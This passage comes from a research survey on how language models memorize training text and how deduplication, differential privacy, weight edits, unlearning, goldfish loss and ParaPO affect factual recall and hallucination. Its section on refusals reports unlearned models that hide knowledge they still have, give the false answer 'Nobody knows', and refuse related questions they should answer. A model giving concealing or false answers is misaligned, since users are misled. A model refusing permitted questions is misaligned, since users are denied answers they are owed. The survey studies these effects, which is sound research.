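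The experiment shows that noise can prevent both learning a fact and memorizing a short text. It can't be used to tell the two apart, because it also prompted the models with the opening words of the training sentences.

### VaultGemma: copying and accuracy in the same model

VaultGemma is the best test of the trade-off so far, because researchers have measured both copying and accuracy in it. Google ran the extraction test on about a million samples of training text, with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, and counted both exact copies and near-copies that differed by at most 10%. It found no detectable memorization in VaultGemma, but did detect it in every non-private Gemma model.

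The accuracy results are much worse. The table gives FactScores from Ramesh and colleagues, along with Google's own results on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Other Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |
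| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | – | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scored nearly three quarters lower than Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, but only slightly lower on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense (46.2 against 49.3). Models can learn common sense from many documents, while a trivia answer may depend on only a few. FactScore also dropped less than TriviaQA, probably because a model can stick to general claims when it writes freely but has to give one particular fact when it answers a trivia question.

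The science result is the most striking because VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though its training data probably included the articles. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before any of these articles existed, and its makers left Wikipedia out of its training data.

Neither Gemma model is an exact match for VaultGemma, though. Gemma 3 1B is the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture but has twice as many weights. Some of the AI topics, such as GPT-4.5, date from 2025, after Google released Gemma 2. Because VaultGemma was trained on Gemma 2's mixture, it could not have learned about them even without differential privacy.

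Copying can also be reduced without DP. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models, which were trained without DP, memorize significantly less than all earlier Gemma models. The smallest, with one billion weights, memorizes less than the larger ones. VaultGemma's clean result may therefore be partly due to its size and how weakly it learned its data, as well as to the DP guarantee.

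The privacy budget alone does not predict how much a model will copy. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with the same ε and δ but different training settings, such as batch size and learning rate, and found significant differences in how much the models memorized. A developer comparing privacy with accuracy therefore has to measure copying as well.

### Newer private models and untested remedies

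Google's later work on private training includes much smaller models for narrower jobs. In October 2026 it described a system for training the next-word predictor in Gboard, its phone keyboard, on users' typing. According to PyTorchKR's *Google의 TEE 기반 연합 학습(FL) 외부에서 검증 가능한 차등 프라이버시로 Gboard 모델* (2026), a Korean-language summary, the best version cut the privacy budget to about a third of the previous model's, and typing speed stayed the same. But these models have at most 10 million weights and aren't used to answer factual questions. For larger models, Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presents a method for privately fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would keep its general knowledge but learn little from documents unlike the rest.

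Theory does not rule out private models that make fewer errors. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) study an idealized generator that receives an endless stream of valid strings and must eventually produce only valid ones. They prove that a private generator can also do this for any countable collection of languages. But the generator may take arbitrarily long and can choose which valid strings to produce, so the result has little bearing on a model that must state a specific fact, such as Marwick's trade.

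Ramesh and colleagues tried a method that adds less noise to the weights it ranks as most important, but it did not meaningfully reduce the trade-off, and they found gaps in its privacy proof. They also report that *PEARL* (2026) found that applying DP while a model answers from retrieved documents increases hallucination too.

Nobody in these studies trained a private model to say "I don't know". Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that doing so could reduce the trade-off but doubt that it would remove it. The approach looks promising because DP blocks what a model would learn from one record, whereas developers can teach abstention with thousands of examples. If those examples contain nothing private, developers can teach it without adding noise. The model would still not learn that Marwick repaired church clocks, but it might stop inventing another trade for her.

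## Removing memorized text from a trained model

Developers can apply deduplication and differential privacy only before or during training. If a finished model recites a text, its developer can retrain it, which is expensive, or try to remove the text by changing the weights. How much accuracy the model loses when its weights are changed depends partly on whether it stores recited text and recalled facts in the same weights. If the sentence about Ilse Marwick's church clocks shares its weights with the fact it states, removing the sentence will damage the model's recall of the fact.

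### Where a model stores texts and facts

Single facts seem easier to locate in a model than whole passages. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a model can encode a fact at one specific point, but its memory of a paragraph depends on many triggers, which are short sequences in the prompt that each help it recall the text that follows. Huang and colleagues add that this kind of memory is entangled with general language ability, which makes it hard to remove cleanly.

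Other evidence suggests that recitation and recall are at least partly separate. *Guess or Recall?* reports that switching off attention blocks, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, in the highest layers reduced copying while performance held up. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it, so in those cases the fact cannot simply be stored as a memorized sentence.

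### An edit based on curvature

Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire developed an edit that suppresses recitation in general, without a list of texts to remove. It relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction is flat if the penalty hardly changes.

They applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, in the MLP blocks, which process each token's representation separately:

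1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back from the output side.
2. From these records they computed the main directions of the inputs, *v<sub>j</sub>*, and of the gradients, *u<sub>i</sub>*. Each direction has a strength, *μ<sub>j</sub>* or *λ<sub>i</sub>*.
3. They split *W* into components, one for each pair of directions, and estimated the curvature of each component as *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>*.
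4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If *S* is the set of pairs they kept, the edited matrix is

$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}$$

For example, if a matrix had four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, the edit would keep only the first, since 12 is 60% of the total of 20.

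Memorized text can be found in the flat directions, even though earlier research linked memorization with sharp curvature, because flatness is measured as an average over many texts. The loss on any one memorized text rises steeply if the weights move in certain directions, but those directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction looks ten times flatter despite its sharp curvature for one text.

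Measurements inside the model fit this explanation. In one layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on passages that the original model recited almost perfectly. Some came from its training data, and others were historical quotations for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The researchers compared the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard compression method, drops the directions that contribute least to a weight matrix. The comparison included perplexity, for which lower values are better.

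| | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit also suppressed most near-copies. Under the looser score, the model still reproduced 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations.

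The effect on other abilities varied widely. The edited model's scores were 95–106% of the original model's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt includes a source text. They fell to 74–86% on closed-book questions, which the model had to answer from its weights alone, and to 66–74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model worked through the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

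Removing memorized text reduced accuracy more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city barely changed, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from a related measure in an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

An edit that nearly eliminated copying also reduced factual recall in the same model. Its effect on hallucination is less certain, because the closed-book scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals. But the edit does not teach the model to say "I don't know", so the model probably replaced many of the lost correct answers with false ones.

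### Shared storage or a blunt edit?

The edit may remove facts because the model stores them in the same weights as the text it recites. In support of this, Merullo and colleagues found that closed-book questions and arithmetic activated the flat directions more than logic problems did, and that the edit reduced performance most on the tasks that used these directions most.

But the edit would produce the same pattern even if the model stored facts and texts entirely separately. It removes anything that only a few of the sampled texts use, and a sample of 20 million tokens can contain very little about any one company's chief executive, so such a fact would look flat for the same reason a memorized passage does. One would expect such a blunt edit to cause the steep losses on rare relations and the small losses on common ones. The damage to arithmetic also suggests that the edit removes more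 than memorized text, although models may have memorized some sums.

The SVD result supports the same conclusion, since a method that uses no curvature information suppressed recitation about as well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the directions SVD drops may happen to overlap with the flat ones. Merullo and colleagues suspect this but did not test it directly.

A mathematical model offers a reason why useful knowledge can disappear along with memorized noise. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studied a linear predictor with *r* useful features and *d* noise features of variance 1, trained on *n* examples. A useful feature becomes mixed up with the noise if its variance is below

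$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 100 noise features and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting the flat directions removes any feature weaker than that along with the noise. Rare facts in a language model may be equivalent to these weak features, though the study did not test factual recall.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Keeping only about 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the classifier's accuracy on photographs, while its accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. The same separation was not possible in the last layer. In another experiment, with mislabelled photographs, the separation was cleaner when they estimated curvature from correctly labelled examples only. The choice of sample therefore affects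 what the edit removes, and a developer might protect rare facts by including more text about them in the sample. Nobody has tested this, and Bernstein and colleagues warn against treating their results as a recipe for editing large models.

Narrower edits are a better test of whether recitation and recall can be separated. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed only what selected neurons contribute to the model's next-token predictions, with at most five changes per passage. They applied these edits one after another for 100 passages that OLMo-7B recited, and compared the results with those of REVS, an earlier method that makes far more changes.

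| | Passages no longer recited | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method, after 50 passages | 92% | −1.3 points |
| New method, after 100 passages | 98% | −15.3 points |
| REVS, after 50 passages | 88% | −1.2 points |
| REVS, after 100 passages | 89% | −0.8 points |

The table shows recitation under greedy decoding. When Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs per passage by several methods, they could still recover 26% of the passages after REVS and 3.7% after their own method. The large drop in factual accuracy came with general damage to the model, whose score on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell by almost as much. The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. After the edits for all 100 passages, perplexity had risen by 1.5 in the best of three orders and by 108 in the worst.

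These results show that a developer can stop a model from reciting dozens of passages without making it lose many unrelated facts. That is hard to explain if recitation and recall share all their storage, so the blunt edit seems the better explanation for most of the losses in the Goodfire experiment. But neither study checked whether the model still knew the facts in the passages it had stopped reciting.

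The narrow edits may also damage those facts, because they work by making a particular word less likely. They disrupted 19% of correct predictions of the same words in other contexts, compared with 4% for REVS. An edit that suppresses "clocks" in the biographer's sentence might therefore also suppress it when someone asks about Marwick's trade.

### Confining memorized text during training

Developers could train a model to keep memorized text in weights that they can later delete, instead of searching for the text after training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan tried this in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) after finding that natural text is particularly hard to remove. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. Removing the repeated stories damaged the model more than removing repeated strings of random tokens did, presumably because the stories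 relied on the same mechanisms as ordinary language.

Their first attempt reserved some neurons for repeated texts and the rest for everything else. The model learned less well, and deleting the reserved neurons still made it worse because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

In the version that worked, most neurons learn from every text. In the small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons were shared in this way, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identification number that switches on a fixed subset of the sinks whenever the text appears. Training on other texts tends to overwrite the details of any one text in the shared neurons, but that text's sinks are active less often, so they retain those details. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

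Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. Deleting the sinks at least halved the gap between how well the models predicted repeated stories and new ones. The models then predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data, and at least as well as models trained on deduplicated data. So they kept some of the benefit of repetition while memorizing less.

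The study measured prediction, not extraction or factual accuracy. The method should preserve facts that many different texts mention, such as the baking career of Marwick's climbing partner, because the shared neurons are trained on them repeatedly. If the only source for the fact about the church clocks is one agency article with 50 copies, that fact may well be stored in the sinks and removed along with the article's wording. The method also requires developers to recognize copies. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but much less well at 50%.

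### What models say after unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. Most studies of its effect on hallucination test the removal of facts, but stopping regurgitation requires removing only the wording. Their results therefore show what happens when a measure against copying removes more than it needs to, or when the law requires a developer to delete the information itself.

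A common approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the text to be forgotten. If that text says Marwick made clocks, the model becomes less likely to answer "clocks" when asked what Marwick made, but it isn't trained to give a different answer. If "compasses" is now the most likely answer, the model will give it, even though it is false.

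Published examples follow this pattern. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. In the books, a gift of clothing frees the house-elf Dobby, but the model's answer was that he received "a large sum of money from a wealthy donor". In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked models about an invented author born in Brussels. After one existing unlearning method, the model gave her birthplace as London.

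Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, measured how often this happens in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They applied several unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biographies of invented authors. A second language model then judged whether each answer still revealed the fact and, if not, whether it was a fabrication, a refusal or incoherent text. The table shows the results when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, with the paper's figures converted to shares of all answers.

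| Method | Reveals the fact | Fabrication | Refusal | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on data to keep | 78.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 68.0% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| R²MU, which scrambles internal representations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| REDaCT | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With gradient ascent, nearly every answer that no longer revealed the fact was fabricated. The overall fabrication rate was only 23% because the method usually failed to remove the fact, so a more effective version might cause more hallucination. R²MU avoided fabrication only because the model stopped producing usable answers.

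The researchers' own method, REDaCT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A detector checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. When it finds a fact the model is supposed to forget, the system cuts off the reasoning and inserts a learned signal that steers the model toward a refusal. The model still stores the information, but the result shows that keeping a model from stating a fact need not make it invent another.

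### Refusals that hide knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model does not by itself teach the model to say it doesn't know. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked models about hazardous biology before and after unlearning. The original model refused 1.85% of the questions. After RMU, a method that randomizes internal representations, it refused 1.36%. Adding training on "I don't know" answers raised the refusal rate to 63%, but the model refused both the question and a simple follow-up only 26% of the time.

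Gu and colleagues got more stable refusals by training the model's internal state on these questions to resemble its state during a refusal. When they combined this training with RMU, the model refused 61% of questions once and 45% twice. With a different unlearning method, it refused 64% once and 63% twice.

They also found that a model can choose "I don't know" because of the option's position. After unlearning with variants of gradient ascent, models often chose it when it was the last option in a multiple-choice question, but they chose an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California about as often in the same position. When the researchers randomized the position of "I don't know", one such model chose it 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance with five options.

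Refusals can also hide knowledge the model still has. One refusal-trained model in the same study often declined open questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, want a model both to lose the information and to acknowledge the loss. They trained image-and-text models to refuse questions about invented people, and separately lowered the probability of the answers to be forgotten. One model refused well in open conversation, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 49% to 1.7%. A model that knew nothing would guess right more often than that, so this one may have learned to avoid the correct answer, which is not real forgetting by the researchers' own definition.

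The wording of a refusal can also make it false. Tan and colleagues reduced attention to the words that carry a fact and reported no hallucinations on the original questions, but the rate rose to 7% when they reworded the questions. When asked where the author from Brussels was born, their model answered "Nobody knows." This answer is false, and a user could reasonably take it as a claim about the historical record.

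Refusals can also spread to questions the model should still answer. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers trained a model to respond "No idea" about certain topics, then generated 4,000 answers on closely related ones. The model refused 3.4% of the time overall, but 9% of the time on questions related to the Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

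## Training methods that keep the facts and lose the wording

Editing a trained model to remove a memorized text can also remove facts. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning the exact wording, or train it afterwards to paraphrase. Several such methods greatly reduce copying with little loss on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks seldom test recall of rare names and dates, the details a model is most likely to make up.

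### How the goldfish loss works

The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training penalty. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced it as a small change to ordinary training. The model still reads the omitted tokens when it predicts later ones, but training never rewards it for producing them. If *G<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, the penalty for a text of *L* tokens is

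$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where |*G*| is the number of tokens that count.

To recite the text later, the model has to guess every omitted token correctly. Suppose training omits 12 tokens of a 48-token passage, and the model has learned the other 36 perfectly. If it has a 0.5 probability of guessing each omitted token correctly, it reproduces the whole passage with probability 0.5<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.02%. After one wrong guess, the model usually continues with different text. When Hans and colleagues omitted about one token in four, the models first departed from a text at an omitted token in 81% of cases.

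Training has to omit the same tokens every time a text appears, because a model trained on a different random selection each time would eventually learn them all. The program therefore hashes the *h* tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1, and the same tokens always produce the same number. If the number is below 1/*k*, the program omits the next token, so it omits about one token in *k*. When two websites carry the same article under different headers, the program omits almost exactly the same tokens from both copies.

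A small *h* would also hide common phrases. With *h* = 7, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power", because the same tokens precede that word wherever the name occurs. Hans and colleagues used *h* = 13, because runs of 13 tokens seldom recur unless someone has copied them.

### When the omitted token carries the fact

Suppose the program omits "clocks" from the sentence "Ilse Marwick repaired church clocks for eleven years before she set foot in a cave." Even if 50 websites republish the sentence, none of the copies will train the model to produce that word, because the program omits it from every one. When the model reaches that point, it may guess "organs" or "bells", and the wrong word stops the copying but makes the sentence false.

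Hans and colleagues show what training can hide by applying a simpler rule, which omits every fourth token, to the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The omitted tokens include the "four" in the Dursleys' address and the middle of "Grunnings", the firm Mr Dursley runs.

Facts that several writers report in their own words are much less likely to be hidden, because different preceding words give different hashes. If the program omits one token in four, a one-token fact has a 25% chance of being hidden when only one wording exists, about 6% with two wordings and less than 2% with three. A single document may also provide a second wording by stating the fact twice. Longer names are more likely to be affected. With one wording, the chance of losing at least one of three tokens is 58%, although a model can often complete a name from the rest of it. The goldfish loss should therefore do the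 most damage to monofacts, which are already the hardest facts for models to learn.

*k* determines how much protection against copying a developer gets for each fact put at risk. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that the model guesses each omitted token correctly with probability 0.5 and knows all the rest perfectly.

| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted tokens in a 48-token passage | 24 | 12 | About 1 |
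| Chance of reproducing those 48 tokens | Below 0.00001% | 0.02% | About 50% |
| Chance of reproducing 500 tokens | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Chance that a given one-token fact is hidden | 50% | 25% | 2% |

A setting of 50 puts few facts at risk and still makes it very hard for the model to recite a whole page. It does much less for short passages, since about 38% of 48-token passages would contain no omitted token.

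Hans and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to compare the meaning of the models' continuations with that of the originals. The model with ordinary training scored 97%, the one trained with the goldfish loss 75%, and one that had not trained on the texts 5%. They conclude that the goldfish model retains knowledge from its training texts. This is plausible, but they did not test whether names and dates survive, and a continuation in which Marwick repaired church organs would also score highly.

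### Tests on larger models

The original experiments used fairly small models. Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. It memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at *k* = 4. They also trained models with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. These models copied hardly more at *k* = 3 and *k* = 4 than a model that had never seen the passages.

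Benchmark scores showed no systematic difference between the two kinds of training, but the method uses more text. At *k* = 4, a model has to process about 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Training passages can also still be detected. With one standard attack, Hans and colleagues correctly identified 88.5% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other passages.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested much longer passages. They trained models with one, three and eight billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared up to 128 times, and omitted one token in 50. They measured copying with ROUGE-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the text. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18.

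After 128 exposures, the largest model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts with ordinary training. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. These scores were still above the level of unrelated text, and copying tended to increase with model size and repetition.

The largest goldfish model also scored slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart on most benchmarks, such as an easy science test (76.9% against 76.0%). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, it scored 27.0% against 24.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so neither model had learned enough for MMLU to show a loss of knowledge.

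Xu and colleagues found another way to reduce copying while still training with the ordinary loss. Models recite a passage most readily when it appeared at the start of a training sequence, so the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence with unrelated book text and left the rest in place. After 128 exposures to the remaining text, the eight-billion-parameter model's copying score was 0.18, compared with 0.97 under the usual arrangement. Yet the model predicted those passages far better than it had after a single exposure, with perplexity falling from 82 to 3.6. This means it had learned a good deal about the text but could recite little of it, though the researchers did not check whether it had learned the facts.

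Much larger models can memorize text after very few exposures. Singh, Singhania and colleagues continued training Llama models on Wikipedia articles and asked them for the last 50 tokens of each one (*Democratizing AI*, 2025). After six passes, models with up to 13 billion weights had memorized less than 1% of the articles, but Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 67%. The two 70B models memorized about 5% after a single pass. For models of this size, removing duplicates may not be enough to prevent copying.

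Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with the goldfish loss at *k* = 2, which omits half of all tokens. Copying fell to about the level of articles they had left out of the continued training. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, that level was already above 10%, and copying still rose slightly during the new training. They suspect that the model had learned the omitted tokens in its original training, which the goldfish loss cannot undo. They measured only copying, and because this setting omits so many tokens, it is also the one most likely to hide facts from the model.

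### Apertus

The largest test of the goldfish loss in a full training run is Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on 15 trillion tokens while leaving one token in 50 out of the loss, chosen by a hash of the previous 50 tokens. The training data included book passages that appeared between one and 128 times. The researchers prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of these passages and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. ROUGE-L stayed at about 0.18, the score for unrelated books, regardless of how often a passage had appeared or how long the prompt was.

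Under greedy decoding, the models often fell into repetitive loops, which alone could have kept the copying scores low. But when the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, the text was nearly as varied as the originals and copying did not increase.

It is hard to tell how much of this result comes from the goldfish loss, because there was no 70-billion-weight model trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. A model that had learned everything except the omitted tokens should copy an average of about 50 tokens before reaching the first omitted one. After 128 exposures, the longest run that Apertus 70B shared with the original averaged only six or seven tokens, compared with five for passages it had never seen, so the model seems to have barely memorized these passages. Dilution is a likely reason, since the Hubble experiments showed that the same number of copies leads to less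 memorization in a larger training set. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that an unprotected 70-billion-weight model might memorize passages after two or three exposures, but they base this on training runs about 180 times shorter.

Apertus did recite some famous works. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from texts such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web contains many versions of these texts, with different line breaks and spacing. A single changed token alters the hash at the next 50 positions, so training hides different tokens in different versions and the model eventually learns them all. The goldfish loss, like deduplication, therefore protects least well against copying the texts that people reproduce most. In the same way, a model can learn a fact hidden in one passage from another passage that words it differently.

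Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the method preserved performance on other tasks. In a preliminary test, a three-billion-parameter model matched a standard model's training loss with 30–40% fewer tokens, but it used a new optimizer and several other changes besides the goldfish loss. That comparison can't show how the goldfish loss affects factual recall. The developers also warn that Apertus may still hallucinate.

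### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Paraphrase Preference Optimization, or ParaPO, works on a model that has already memorized text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, applied it in three steps:

1. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 segments that it continued most faithfully.
2. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, reword each segment.
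3. They trained the model to prefer the rewording to the original.

If *x* is the original and *y* the paraphrase, the penalty for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model now assigns to a text, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If the paraphrase becomes about 150 times more probable and the original about 150 times less probable, the penalty falls to 0.31.

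Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). They applied both unlearning methods to the same collection of books they used for the test. All figures in the table are percentages. The web and book columns give the share of passages that the model continued with a near-copy. The creative column gives the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 words or word fragments) in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. For the quotations column, the researchers asked the model for the openings of well-known books and poems, identified by title, and counted close matches.

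| | Web copying | Book copying | Creative copying | Quotations recalled | MMLU | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent on the books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| NPO on the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 63.9 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
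| ParaPO with random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 61.2 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with ParaPO | 29.5 | 0.6 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 70.8 | 86.5 | 68.3 |

Unlearning the books stopped the model from copying them but did little to reduce other copying. ParaPO cut book copying in Llama from 15.6% to 1.6% without training on the test passages, and it also reduced copying from the web and in creative writing. Ordinary training on the paraphrases had much less effect, so learning a second wording does not by itself stop the model from reproducing the first. Training on segments that the model had not memorized also worked poorly.

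Both models lost little knowledge. Llama dropped 2.8 points on MMLU and somewhat more on the maths and reasoning tests, while Qwen dropped 1.1 points on MMLU and improved slightly on the other two. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether a model hallucinates more when it writes freely.

The fall in quotation recall, from 26.5% to 1.5%, is more worrying. When a user asks for the opening of a particular poem, only the exact words are correct. A model that presents a paraphrase as the poem's text makes a false statement about the poem. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether the answers matched, so some of the failures may have been refusals or the wrong passage. Either way, correct answers became rarer as a direct result of training against copying.

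ParaPO also mainly affects long copies. In stories written by Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, ParaPO cut the share of copied 11-grams from 7.5% to 3.8% but barely changed the share of copied 5-grams. The model seems to start copying a passage and then depart from it. ParaPO had little effect on how often the stories reused characters and events from existing books.

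### Restoring quotation with a system prompt

Chen and colleagues restored most of the lost quotations by making the preference depend on a system prompt, an instruction a developer places before the conversation. They used the system prompt "Copying: Yes" for some training pairs and "Copying: No" for others, and reversed the preference in the "Yes" pairs so that the model favoured the original wording. They also mixed in an equal amount of general preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

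The next table shows the results for Tulu 3.

| | Web copying | Book copying | Creative copying | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 61.8 | – | 26.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3, told to be original | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 17.3 |
| Tulu 3 with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 5.5 |
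| Prompt-controlled ParaPO, "No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 10.5 |
| Prompt-controlled ParaPO, "Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 27.5 |

The model recalled 27.5% of quotations when copying was allowed, almost as many as before. With copying forbidden, it copied less than half as many web passages as the original Tulu. Telling an ordinary Tulu model to be original reduced copying much less. When the general preference data was left out of training, forbidding copying almost eliminated it on web passages, but the score for knowledge and reasoning dropped to 65.0 and the quality of the model's answers collapsed.

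ParaPO reduces regurgitation, but the memorized wording must still be in the weights, because a two-word prompt can bring the quotations back. Anyone who controls the system prompt can reverse much of the effect.

Ordinary instruction tuning had already reduced copying a good deal. Tulu 3's developers trained it on example conversations, preferences and tasks with checkable answers, but took no special measures against copying. Its copying of web text fell from 33.4% to 19.9% and its copying of books from 16.0% to 1.2%, while its knowledge and reasoning scores rose by 12 points and its recall of quotations stayed about the same.

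The rise in Tulu's knowledge and reasoning score does not show that it knows more facts, because much of the rise could come from better maths. For Llama, that score equals the average of the MMLU, maths and reasoning scores in the earlier table. The drop in copying may also come more from a change in how the model responds than from a loss of memorised text, because a model trained to answer requests is less likely to continue whatever text it receives.

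### Learning from different treatments of the same material

ParaPO uses paraphrases to change what a model tends to write. Paraphrases can also replace repeated copies in the original training data, but earlier studies differ on how well this works. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, whereas Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases made facts harder to learn.

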